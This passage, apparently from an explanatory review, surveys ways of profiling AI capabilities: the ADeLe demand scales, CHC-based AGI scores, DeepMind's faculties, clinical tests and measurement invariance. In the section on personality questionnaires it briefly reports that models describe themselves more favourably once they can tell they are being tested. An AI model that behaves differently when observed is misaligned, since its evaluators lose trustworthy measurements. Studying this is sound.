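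The team collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them published at AI conferences in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated every item on every scale, for a total of 289,944 ratings. For each rating, the model received a description of the scale, with three example items per level, and had to reason step by step before choosing a number.

Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and used the majority rating for the rest. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 usually counts as good. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before the discussions, and GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, so GPT-4o was about as good a rater as any of the five. The check shows that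 different raters can apply the scales consistently, but not that the levels are correct, because nobody counted how many people in 10,000 could solve a level-4 item.

### From ratings to a capability level

To find a model's level on one scale, the researchers group the items by their rating on that scale and calculate the model's success rate at each level. Hardly any items require only one capability, so the researchers leave out any item rated higher on another scale. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. The model's capability level is the demand at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

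For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, the level on natural-science knowledge is 4.3. With an illustrative slope of 1.5, the S-shaped curve σ from item response theory gives the chance of success at demand d as

P = σ(1.5 × (4.3 − d)).

The model would succeed on about 88% of items at demand 3, 61% at demand 4 and 26% at demand 5. A model with a level of 4.3 would therefore still fail some items with demands below 4.3.

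Unlike a benchmark score, the level hardly depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 items behind this curve. If a tester added 500 copies of every level-5 item to the test, that score would drop below 40%, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and Llama's own level would still be 4.3. The level can still change if new items combine the demands differently, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* version.

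Levels above 5 are less trustworthy. The researchers assume that every model would fail completely at level 20, and they give this imaginary data point half the total weight when they fit the curve. If a model still solves most items at level 5, its curve crosses 50% beyond the data, at a point that depends heavily on this assumption.

Once a system has a profile, a tester can compare that profile with an item's demands. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four capabilities, and an item demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system has more than enough of three capabilities but is two levels short on the second, so the tester would predict failure and could explain why. A tester who compared only averages would have predicted success, since the system's average level is 2.25 and the item's average demand is only 1.25.

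### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

A good test of logical reasoning should include items at many levels of logical reasoning and require little else. Most of the 20 benchmarks fell short in one way or the other. The questions from a Chinese civil service examination, which their publishers describe as a test of logical reasoning, also required considerable ability on nearly every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time had too narrow a range of difficulty to distinguish a fair reasoner from a good one. Most benchmarks had no items that required spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds.

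Zhou and colleagues use the scales in their supplement to examine conflicting claims about whether language models can reason. GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, has low reasoning demands, so near-perfect scores show only that a model can solve simple arithmetic word problems. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that developers often cite as evidence of reasoning, mainly demands expert knowledge. Its harder subset, GPQA Diamond, demands more knowledge but slightly less reasoning. The problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad mostly rate 4 or 5 on reasoning. A model can therefore do very well on one "reasoning" benchmark and badly on another without contradiction. One small DeepSeek model scored 62% on the easy half of a set of olympiad-style problems and 13% on the hard half, where more items were at reasoning level 4.

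*The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed 2025 paper, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Performance collapsed as the number of discs grew, and the paper concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the puzzles' reasoning demands stayed in the middle of the scale while volume rose, and they attribute the collapse to volume. This explanation depends on treating volume and reasoning as separate. Every move in a long solution may be easy, but keeping hundreds of moves consistent is arguably part of reasoning, and the scales define reasoning to exclude it.

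### Profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families: six from OpenAI (up to o1), five Llama models from Meta, and four small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its larger R1. Levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logical and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also on picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. The result for understanding other minds is based on only about 300 items. In both families with models of several sizes, the largest model was barely more capable than the second largest.

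All 15 models are now old, and the project page, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, shows profiles for the same 15. Today's leading models would be hard to profile with these items because o1 already solved 84% of them. On some scales, the best of the 15 also had estimated levels above 5, where the imaginary data point matters most. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding harder items and a second set of scales from 5 to 10, only for items that now rate 5+, so that existing ratings would stay valid.

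### Predicting success on new items

The best evidence for the scales is that they help predict which items a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a separate program that predicts the model's success on an item before the model attempts it. Each assessor was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. Its only inputs were the item's 18 demand ratings and its unguessability.

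They compared it with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was another random forest, which received an average of numerical codes for the question's words. The other was a small Llama model that they had trained further to predict success from the question. In the supplement, they add a much simpler assessor, a random forest that uses only GPT-4o's rating of each item's overall difficulty from 1 to 5.

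The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the assessor predicts success. It is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen item that the model solved than to a randomly chosen item that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

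| Assessor's information | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 demands and unguessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| question text, read by a small Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| average of word codes | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| one difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The *Nature* version gives 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand ratings, the same as the earlier figures to two decimal places.

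The demand ratings did no better than the small Llama on familiar tasks, but they did better on new material, which matters more in practice. The assessor based on word codes did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which words went with easy items in the old benchmarks. The demand ratings also gave more accurate probabilities. On new benchmarks, their average error was 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the small Llama.

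A one-capability theory would give each item a single difficulty rating. The full set of ratings beats that single rating by 0.11 on both familiar and new tasks, so the kind of difficulty clearly matters. On new benchmarks, the lead falls to 0.05. Zhou and colleagues think that training on a wider range of benchmarks would restore much of the lost accuracy. They have not tested this, but it is plausible because 20 benchmarks cover few of the possible combinations of demands.

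Reasoning models were also harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of items hard enough that the best models fail them. Nearly all leading models now reason at length, so the o1 figures are probably the better guide to how well the method would work today.

Much of the predictive information is unrelated to capabilities. An assessor that used only the three extraneous properties (an item's length, its novelty and how easy it is to guess) had AUROCs of 0.74, 0.70 and 0.64. On familiar tasks, these properties therefore predict success slightly better than overall difficulty does. An assessor that used only the other 16 ratings still reached 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, so the two sets of information overlap heavily. Harder items also tend to be longer and more unusual.

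### Whether the levels mean what they should

By definition, about three people in ten thousand could solve a level-4 item. Some ratings are hard to reconcile with that. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally–Anne test might rate 4 for understanding other minds. In this test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most children pass by age five. Both GPT-4o and the human raters also gave the top rating on this scale to an exam question about a celebrity who makes gossip worse whether or not she denies it. A great many people would answer that question correctly, as GPT-4o did.

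*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) checked the levels against human results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. If the levels were right, each step up a scale would divide the share of people who succeed by 10. The team estimated that a step divides it by about 32 on the volume scale, 17 on the attention scale and about 5 on the knowledge scale. For comprehension and spatial reasoning the figure was close to 1, so people found the higher levels hardly any harder. On the scale for understanding other minds, higher levels appeared slightly easier, which the team attributes to having too few items.

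These estimates are rough. The people who took the tests do not represent the world's population, so the team used language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. It tested the approach by having the models estimate a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 or 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true results at about 0.83, so the adjustment lowered the correlation.

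Still, the gap between 32 and 1 is too large for levels to be compared across scales. A model at level 4 on knowledge and level 3 on attention may be more impressive at attention, by human standards. Comparing two models on the same scale is safer because the steps are the same for both.

### Whether there are really 18 capabilities

The team chose the scales by asking whether an item could, in principle, require a lot of one capability and none of another, rather than deriving the scales from data. They did much better than the alternatives the team tried. An assessor that used one alternative, Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals, had an AUROC of 0.66 on familiar tasks.

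Six of the 19 properties, including unguessability, predicted almost as well as the full set, with an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks. The most useful properties differed between model families. Logical reasoning was near the top for Meta's and OpenAI's models but was not among the ten most useful for DeepSeek's. Zhou and colleagues argue for keeping the full list because the best six for these models may not be the best six for others.

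Correlations between demands are a more serious problem for the profiles. Most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations, but two pairs correlate above 0.8, both involving the scale for forming and learning new concepts. Leaving out items with a higher demand on another scale does not help when two demands are equally high. A hard olympiad problem may rate 4 on logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and mathematical knowledge, and then it counts towards all three curves. A model that fails such problems only because it lacks the mathematical knowledge will look weak at reasoning too. Writing items that are hard in only one way would solve this, but Zhou and colleagues found few such items for reasoning.

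The spatial scale was also the only one on which higher ratings did not go with more failures, when the researchers looked only at items where spatial reasoning was the highest demand or tied for highest. The small number of spatial items may explain this, but the spatial levels in the 15 profiles still deserve little confidence.

### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the items and was also one of the 15 models tested. Its results were the easiest to predict, but two checks in the supplement suggest this was not because it gave high ratings to items it found hard itself. When DeepSeek-V3 rated the items instead, GPT-4o was still the easiest to predict, and the average AUROC on familiar tasks hardly changed, at 0.835. GPT-4o was also no more likely to get an item wrong when it had disagreed with the human raters about that item. Using a much smaller Llama model as the rater lowered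 the AUROC to 0.80, so the method does need a capable rater.

Some ratings are wrong. GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0, perhaps because they counted biology as a natural science. Such errors matter little in an average over thousands of items, but they matter more to someone who wants to know why a model failed a particular question.

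### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

The prediction that the system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 would fail assumed that a single shortfall is enough to cause failure. That is sometimes false, because strong reasoning can make up for missing knowledge. For example, someone who cannot recall a formula may be able to derive it.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with a simple formula. For each scale, the formula turns the gap between the model's level and the item's demand into a chance of success, pᵢ = σ(level − demand). It then combines these chances, along with the chance of a lucky guess, into a generalised mean:

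S = ((1/n) Σ pᵢʳ)^(1/r).

When r is 1, S is the ordinary average, and a strength can largely make up for a weakness. As r falls, the lowest chances affect S more, and when r is very negative, only the lowest one matters.

Ignoring guessing, the four chances in the example are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. If only the weakest counts, the system has a 12% chance of solving the item. The ordinary average gives 67%. Zhou and colleagues tried three values of r on the real data. A value of 0.25 best separated successes from failures, and it gives 57% in the example.

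That figure is not a reliable probability, because the formula's predictions were off by an average of 11 percentage points even with the best r, and Zhou and colleagues did not report results for a negative r. Still, the result suggests that attributing a failure to the one capability that fell short is often too simple.

The formula is also the only predictor here that uses the capability profiles. The random forests learned directly from the demand ratings and each model's past results, so their AUROC of 0.84 is evidence for the demand ratings, not for the profiles. At its best, the profile formula had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the random forest that used a single difficulty rating. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the forest was trained to make predictions and the formula was not. A fair test would compare two predictors of the same kind on new benchmarks,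 one using a full profile for each model and the other using a single overall level.

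## Capabilities taken from human psychology

Researchers chose the 18 scales in the previous section by judging what an item could require. Psychologists have built a different kind of list from more than a century of test results. It has far more evidence behind it, but almost all of it is about people. Two research groups have drawn on human psychology to list the capabilities an AI system should have. Critics reply that a human test may not measure the same property in a machine.

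### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Spearman's general factor, g, did not explain every pattern in people's scores. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more closely with general knowledge than with skill at puzzles, even among people with similar overall scores. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which they build up through schooling and experience. His student John Horn added more abilities to these two. In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test results and arranged the abilities he found in a hierarchy of three levels.

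The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, merges the two schemes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has g at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The ten main broad abilities are fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, reading and writing, quantitative knowledge, processing speed and reaction speed. The other six are mostly sensory or physical, such as smell and coordination. A narrow ability can be as specific as finding a path through a printed maze.

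The main evidence for CHC is that psychologists gave many tests to many different groups, and factor analysis kept producing similar clusters. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to one person at a time now follow CHC, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because a test designed around ten abilities will tend to show ten clusters. Psychologists also still dispute parts of the hierarchy. Horn did not believe in g, and some critics argue that scores on the broad abilities add little information beyond a person's total score.

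For AI, a bigger limitation is that factor analysis misses any capability on which test-takers do not differ. All healthy adults remember some of yesterday's conversation, so human tests don't need to measure whether someone can keep any memories overnight, but a language model may keep none. The clusters of abilities found in humans may not appear in machines either, and Ilić and Gignac did not find the four they looked for in models' scores.

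### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-wrote, uses CHC to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a widely used but vague term for AI with the breadth of a human mind. The paper defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It drops CHC's six lesser broad abilities, splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and combines the two kinds of speed. This leaves ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score.

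| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

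GPT-5 fell three points short of full marks in reasoning, and two of those points were for induction, which means discovering the rule behind a set of examples. In memory retrieval, both models scored four out of six for producing ideas fluently and zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. Both also scored zero on the storage tasks, which require a system to recall something from an earlier session, such as the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before.

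These figures are judgements rather than measurements in the usual sense. The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, and anyone can grade a system by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may reach different totals and that other weights could be reasonable. Treating long-term memory as one domain, as CHC does, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. The century of research on CHC does not help in choosing the weights. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory originated independently, but the people who adapted it chose the tests and weights specifically for AI.

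*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average hides severe gaps. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because it scored zero for storage. That seems too harsh for a model that many people found useful, but the ordinary average may be too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores.

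Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a developer can paste an entire project into a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) because the model can't remember the project from last week. Web search can similarly make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds expensive and brittle, and expect the use of the context window in place of memory to fail on work that builds up context over days or weeks. A user who only wants the work done may not mind this workaround, so the objection matters mainly if the workaround does fail on longer work.

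The profile is now out of date. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The following month, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared that model's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found evidence on reasoning, programming, science and computer use. It found no direct evaluation of the model on some other proposed dimensions, and no generally accepted test of AGI.

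### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 draws on test scores, experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models. Evidence beyond test scores can distinguish capabilities that can't be separated by correlations between scores alone. For example, some people with amnesia improve at a new skill from day to day without remembering that they have practised it, which suggests that learning a skill and learning a fact are different processes.

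The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are not among CHC's broad abilities. The list also omits processing speed, which is a broad ability in CHC.

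Burnell and colleagues propose three steps. First, testers give a system many tasks aimed at each faculty. They keep the tasks private, vary their format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the tasks and results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system that beats 700 of 1,000 people at reasoning is at the 70th percentile.

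Percentiles avoid the problem of weights, since nothing has to be added up, and they compare systems with actual people instead of an ideal well-educated adult. However, equal gains in score don't produce equal gains in percentile. If people's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, a system that improves from 50 to 55 rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but one that improves from 60 to 65 rises only from about the 98th to the 99.9th. Once a system beats everyone, further progress doesn't change its profile.

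The published profiles describe imaginary systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties where the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won a prize as a test of executive functions.

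In one group of games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. Some models reasoned badly from the start, while others noticed the change but kept to their old plan. A small Claude model wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started. This result is more useful than a low score because it distinguishes noticing a problem from acting on it. In another group of games, teams of creatures with hidden strengths battle each other. Some models kept rechecking what they already knew until it was too late, though all five human testers found the battles easy.

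To measure metacognition, zxsimon suggests using betting games instead of asking a model how confident it is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining scores 0, a player who wants the most points should answer only when at least 80% sure. The player's choices then reveal its confidence, if it is trying to maximise points. zxsimon acknowledges that, for all such tests, success in a small game may not carry over to real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test scores to success in jobs, but AI researchers have little comparable evidence.

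### Clinical tests on language models

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models adapted versions of three human tests, which are short, controlled tasks that clinicians use to find out which mental function has gone wrong in a patient. The adapted set, called NeuroCognition, has versions with text, images or both. The models' errors are more revealing than their overall results, which closely tracked their results on ordinary benchmarks.

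In the spatial working memory test, a player opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds the token, it moves to a box that has not yet held it. A guess is pointless if the player has already ruled out that box. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by one minus the share of pointless guesses. A player who finds all eight tokens in 40 guesses, six of them pointless, scores 1 × (1 − 6/40), or 0.85.

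Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so forgetting accounted for about four-fifths of the points they lost. The models always had the full history, yet several scored close to zero on the harder, image-only version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have difficulty holding information in mind, whereas the difficulty for models is in manipulating information they already have.

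A simpler explanation for much of this is that the models misread the pictures. When Haznitrama and colleagues added a written description that contained no new information, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. A model that could not manipulate the information should have struggled with the description too. A model that cannot see which boxes are open would also reopen empty ones, which the researchers count as a failure of manipulation. On text alone, the best models matched or outscored the human participants on all three tests.

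In the card-sorting test, a player matches cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. For each rule the player completes, the score is five divided by the number of guesses it took. The models came closest to people on this test. When weaker models failed on images, they had usually found the right rule but then stopped following it or returned to a rule that had already failed. But Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 no credit for inferring hidden rules, citing the same card-sorting test as their example. Versions of one clinical test can evidently lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how testers present the cards and how long they let a model reason.

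In the third test, Raven's matrices, the player completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that picture and text versions both measure fluid intelligence, because psychologists define it as independent of format. But the definition alone is not evidence that either version measures it. Which model did better also depended on how the models had to answer. On the text version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54% when they chose from eight options. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 scored 61% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 39%.

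The team also compared which versions of the tests were hard for people and which were hard for models. Two people's patterns of difficulty typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) were about as close to the human pattern, but for the other eight models the correlation was near zero or negative. These figures are only a first indication, since they come from eleven people and ten now-superseded models. They suggest that a model and a person with the same total score may have solved different problems.

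### Which human constructs suit machines

Reasoning, comprehension and planning seem to carry over best to AI systems, because testers can define each by the problem and what counts as solving it. Hendrycks and colleagues give a planning item about a 14-day trip with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, where a travel day counts for both cities. Direct flights run only between London and the other two cities, and the traveller must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only solution is to start in Reykjavik, go to London on day 7 and reach Bucharest on day 10. A tester can check that answer the same way whether a person or a machine produced it.

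Burnell and colleagues generally leave open how a system gets its answers, but they say that automatic pattern matching would not normally count as reasoning. New test items can help to tell the two apart, just as they help to detect memorised answers. Comparing comprehension is complicated because people read with their eyes or fingertips, whereas a language model receives text already divided into tokens. That makes reading easier in one way but helps to explain why models have had trouble with spelling. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

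Memory needs a new definition for AI systems. Psychologists distinguish short-term from long-term memory because the human brain appears to have separate mechanisms for them. A language model has trained parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it, and a context window, and developers often add files in which it can keep notes. None of these closely matches a human memory store. Burnell and colleagues would instead measure how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. For example, a tester could give it 50 facts on Monday, have it do other work all week and ask for the facts on Friday. Burnell and colleagues also include forgetting, because a system that never discards an old address may send a parcel to the wrong house.

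Results on memory tests depend even more than usual on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, in the standard harness. In a harness that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9%, according to AGI Society. A person who lost her train of thought after every move would also do worse, even if her reasoning were sound. Testers should therefore report the harness with any memory score for a language model, whether or not they think the whole system is what counts.

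The word "attention" can be confusing in this field because it is also an engineering term for the calculation by which a language model weighs each token against the others. Every such model has attention in the engineering sense, whether or not it can ignore a distraction. In people, attention matters because they can process only a little at a time. For machines, it is useful to test how much accuracy falls as a tester adds irrelevant material, and whether a system in the middle of a long job notices an unexpected change that should make it stop.

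Processing speed is doubtful as a capability of AI systems. CHC includes it because some people are consistently quicker than others at easy tasks and tend to do better on other tests too. But the same language model, giving the same answers, becomes faster when it runs on better chips. Burnell and colleagues therefore leave speed out of their ten faculties and recommend measuring it separately. Speed still matters to users. A self-driving car must spot a hazard in time, and a program that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed as much weight as reasoning, so faster chips could bring a model closer to meeting their definition of AGI.

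The human concept of working memory has a similar weakness. People can hold only a few items in mind, and tests such as repeating a list of digits measure that limit. A language model can look back at the digits. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory on text, so the tests did not distinguish two models that differed greatly in other respects. If a model doesn't need to hold information in mind, the tests can measure only its ability to manipulate information, which is hard to separate from reasoning.

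The case for working memory as a construct also rests on human data. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount how psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term store, and needed about 25 years of experiments to show that the two are connected but distinct. The existence of a test for this distinction does not show that language models have it.

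### Measurement invariance

Sorting the constructs leaves the main objection unanswered. Even a construct that makes sense for machines may need a different test. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two groups. The usual starting point is a simple equation:

score = intercept + loading × construct + noise.

The construct is the test-taker's level of the property the test is meant to measure. The intercept is the score at level zero, the loading is how many points each extra level adds, and the noise is everything else that affects the score. Suppose people score 20 + 10 × level on a planning test, give or take a few points. Someone who scores 70 is at about level 5.

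Now suppose models have an intercept of 40, perhaps because they have seen similar items in training. A model that scores 70 is only at level 3, and anyone who reads its score by the human scale will overrate it by two levels.

If models instead have the human intercept but a loading of 5, each level adds half as many points as it does for humans. A model that improves from level 3 to level 5 gains 10 points instead of 20, so on the human scale it seems to have improved by one level.

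Noise matters even when the average score is right. People at level 5 might nearly always score between 65 and 75, while models at level 5 score anywhere from 40 to 100 because their answers depend on how the questions are worded. A score of 90 would then be good evidence that a person is at level 7, but poor evidence that a model is.

Full invariance requires all three parts to match. In the definition that Sühr and colleagues take from the psychometrician William Meredith, the spread of scores at any given level must be the same in both groups:

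F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X is the score, ξ is the construct, y is a particular level, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. In words, once the tester knows someone's level, knowing the group should give no further information about the score. One weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only equal loadings across groups. This is enough to compare the gap between two models with the gap between two people, but not to place a model among people. Google DeepMind's percentiles also require equal intercepts, because a higher intercept for models would place a model above people whose level equals or exceeds its own.

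### What went wrong with personality questionnaires

The clearest failures of invariance come from personality tests. In the Big Five Inventory, people rate how well 60 statements describe them, from 1 to 5, and receive scores on five traits, such as extraversion and open-mindedness. Some statements are worded in reverse, so an outgoing person should agree with a statement that describes someone outgoing and disagree with one that describes the opposite. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews the results of giving such questionnaires to language models.

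Three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, which shifted their ratings by up to 1.5 points, a difference in the equation's intercept. Their answers also did not group into the five traits, so the loadings differed too. The models' answers were often consistent with one another. Testers commonly take this as a sign of quality, but agreeing with everything also produces consistent answers. In other studies, models refused nearly 30% of items or gave noticeably different answers to translations of the same item. Models also described themselves more favourably as a questionnaire went on, apparently because they could tell it was a test.

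Average scores on a personality test can make a model appear to have an ordinary human personality even if its answers don't depend on what the statements say. Suppose a model answers 4 to every statement on a scale of 1 to 5. A reversed statement is scored as 6 minus the answer, or 2, so if half the statements for each trait are reversed, the model averages 3 on every trait. Sühr and colleagues report average scores from 2.89 to 3.66 in one human sample, so the model's scores would fall within the human range.

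Sühr and colleagues checked the loadings by giving the inventory to GPT-4 100 times and comparing its answers with those of 470 people. One statement describes a person who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait accounted for 0.60², or 36%, of the variation in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for 6%. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

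This comparison has a flaw, which Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 470 human answers came from different people, while the other 100 came from one model and varied only because it picks its words partly at random. One person who filled in the form 100 times would probably not reproduce the five traits either. The team's earlier work gives the finding stronger support, because they had models answer in the role of many different characters and still found no invariance.

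The test may not even work the same way for different models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had several models answer a 44-item version while imitating real people. When the models had only the people's demographic details, the loadings differed significantly on 16 to 22 items, depending on which two models were compared. The study measured imitations, not the models' own traits, but a researcher who had validated the questionnaire on one model could not have relied on it for another.

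### The case for tests made for AI

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean the robot had died. They argue that the makers of a psychological test choose and score its items to fit a particular population. They also warn that news of a model passing the bar exam may encourage lawyers to trust it. A US judge has already penalised three lawyers for citing cases that AI had invented.

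They want researchers to start from how AI systems vary, define constructs that capture that variation, write test items for them and validate the results on AI systems. Some constructs might overlap with human ones and others might be new. AI researchers would have one large advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model's training data or reorder the answers to a question and see whether the score responds as the theory predicts.

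The proposal has its own difficulties, several of which Sühr and colleagues list. A human test needs a representative sample of people, but nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variations on a few originals. New models also appear so fast that the population may have changed by the time a test is ready. It is also unclear whether a model is like one person or a population, since it can answer as many different personas.

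Sühr and colleagues' argument still allows some uses of human exams. They accept that benchmarks can rank models, though they think the rankings hold mainly for models trained on the same data. Comparing a model with a person is therefore the least reliable use of a test, and it also attracts the most attention.

### Whether capability tests fail too

Evidence about personality does not settle the matter for capabilities. Personality questionnaires collect self-descriptions, which have no correct answers, so a model can agree with every statement without having any of the traits. Reasoning items such as the 14-day travel problem have right answers, which a model must somehow work out if it has not seen them before, so scores on these items depend less on the style of the response.

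Direct evidence that models respond to capability tests as people do is mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models in place of the people on whom exam boards try out new questions. Models often found roughly the same items hard as people did, though the agreement varied widely between subjects and tests. They were much worse at reproducing the items' difficulty values. In one example, the difficulties ran from −2 to 2 and the typical error was 1.90. If the items were spread evenly over that range, assigning every item a difficulty of 0 would have produced a typical error of only 1.15. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

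Invariance may be violated if different items are easy or hard for a model than for people at the same level of ability. A model that does better than people on every item may just have a higher level of ability, which does not violate invariance. As an earlier section described, GPT-4 counted lists of 30 letters far more accurately than lists of 29, a pattern no person would show.

A proper test of whether a construct from human psychology applies to AI models would start with one that plausibly does, such as planning. Researchers would write several sets of new items in different formats and give them to many people and many models under the same conditions. They would then compare people and models with equal total scores item by item. Suppose people who solve 60% of the items overall solve item A 80% of the time and item B 40% of the time. If models with the same total solve item A 40%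 of the time and item B 80% of the time, the total means something different in the two groups.

The researchers could then estimate the intercepts, loadings and noise separately for people and models and check whether they differ by more than chance. Ten models would be far too few, and a hundred versions of the same model would not help much. The three steps that Burnell and colleagues propose would supply much of the data, since people and systems would do the same private tasks, but they don't include a check for invariance.

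Matching patterns would still not prove that the items measure planning in machines, because people and models could share some other strength, such as knowledge of travel timetables. Researchers could test this further by checking whether a person and a model with the same planning score do about equally well on real jobs that require planning. They could also give a model extra training in planning, or limit how long it may reason before it answers, and see whether its planning scores change while its vocabulary scores stay the same.

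Exam boards routinely remove items that are unfairly hard for one group of candidates and keep the rest. If only some planning items worked differently for models than for people, testers could likewise drop them and compare people with models on the others, as long as those still covered what planning involves.

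## Capabilities and methods from the study of animals

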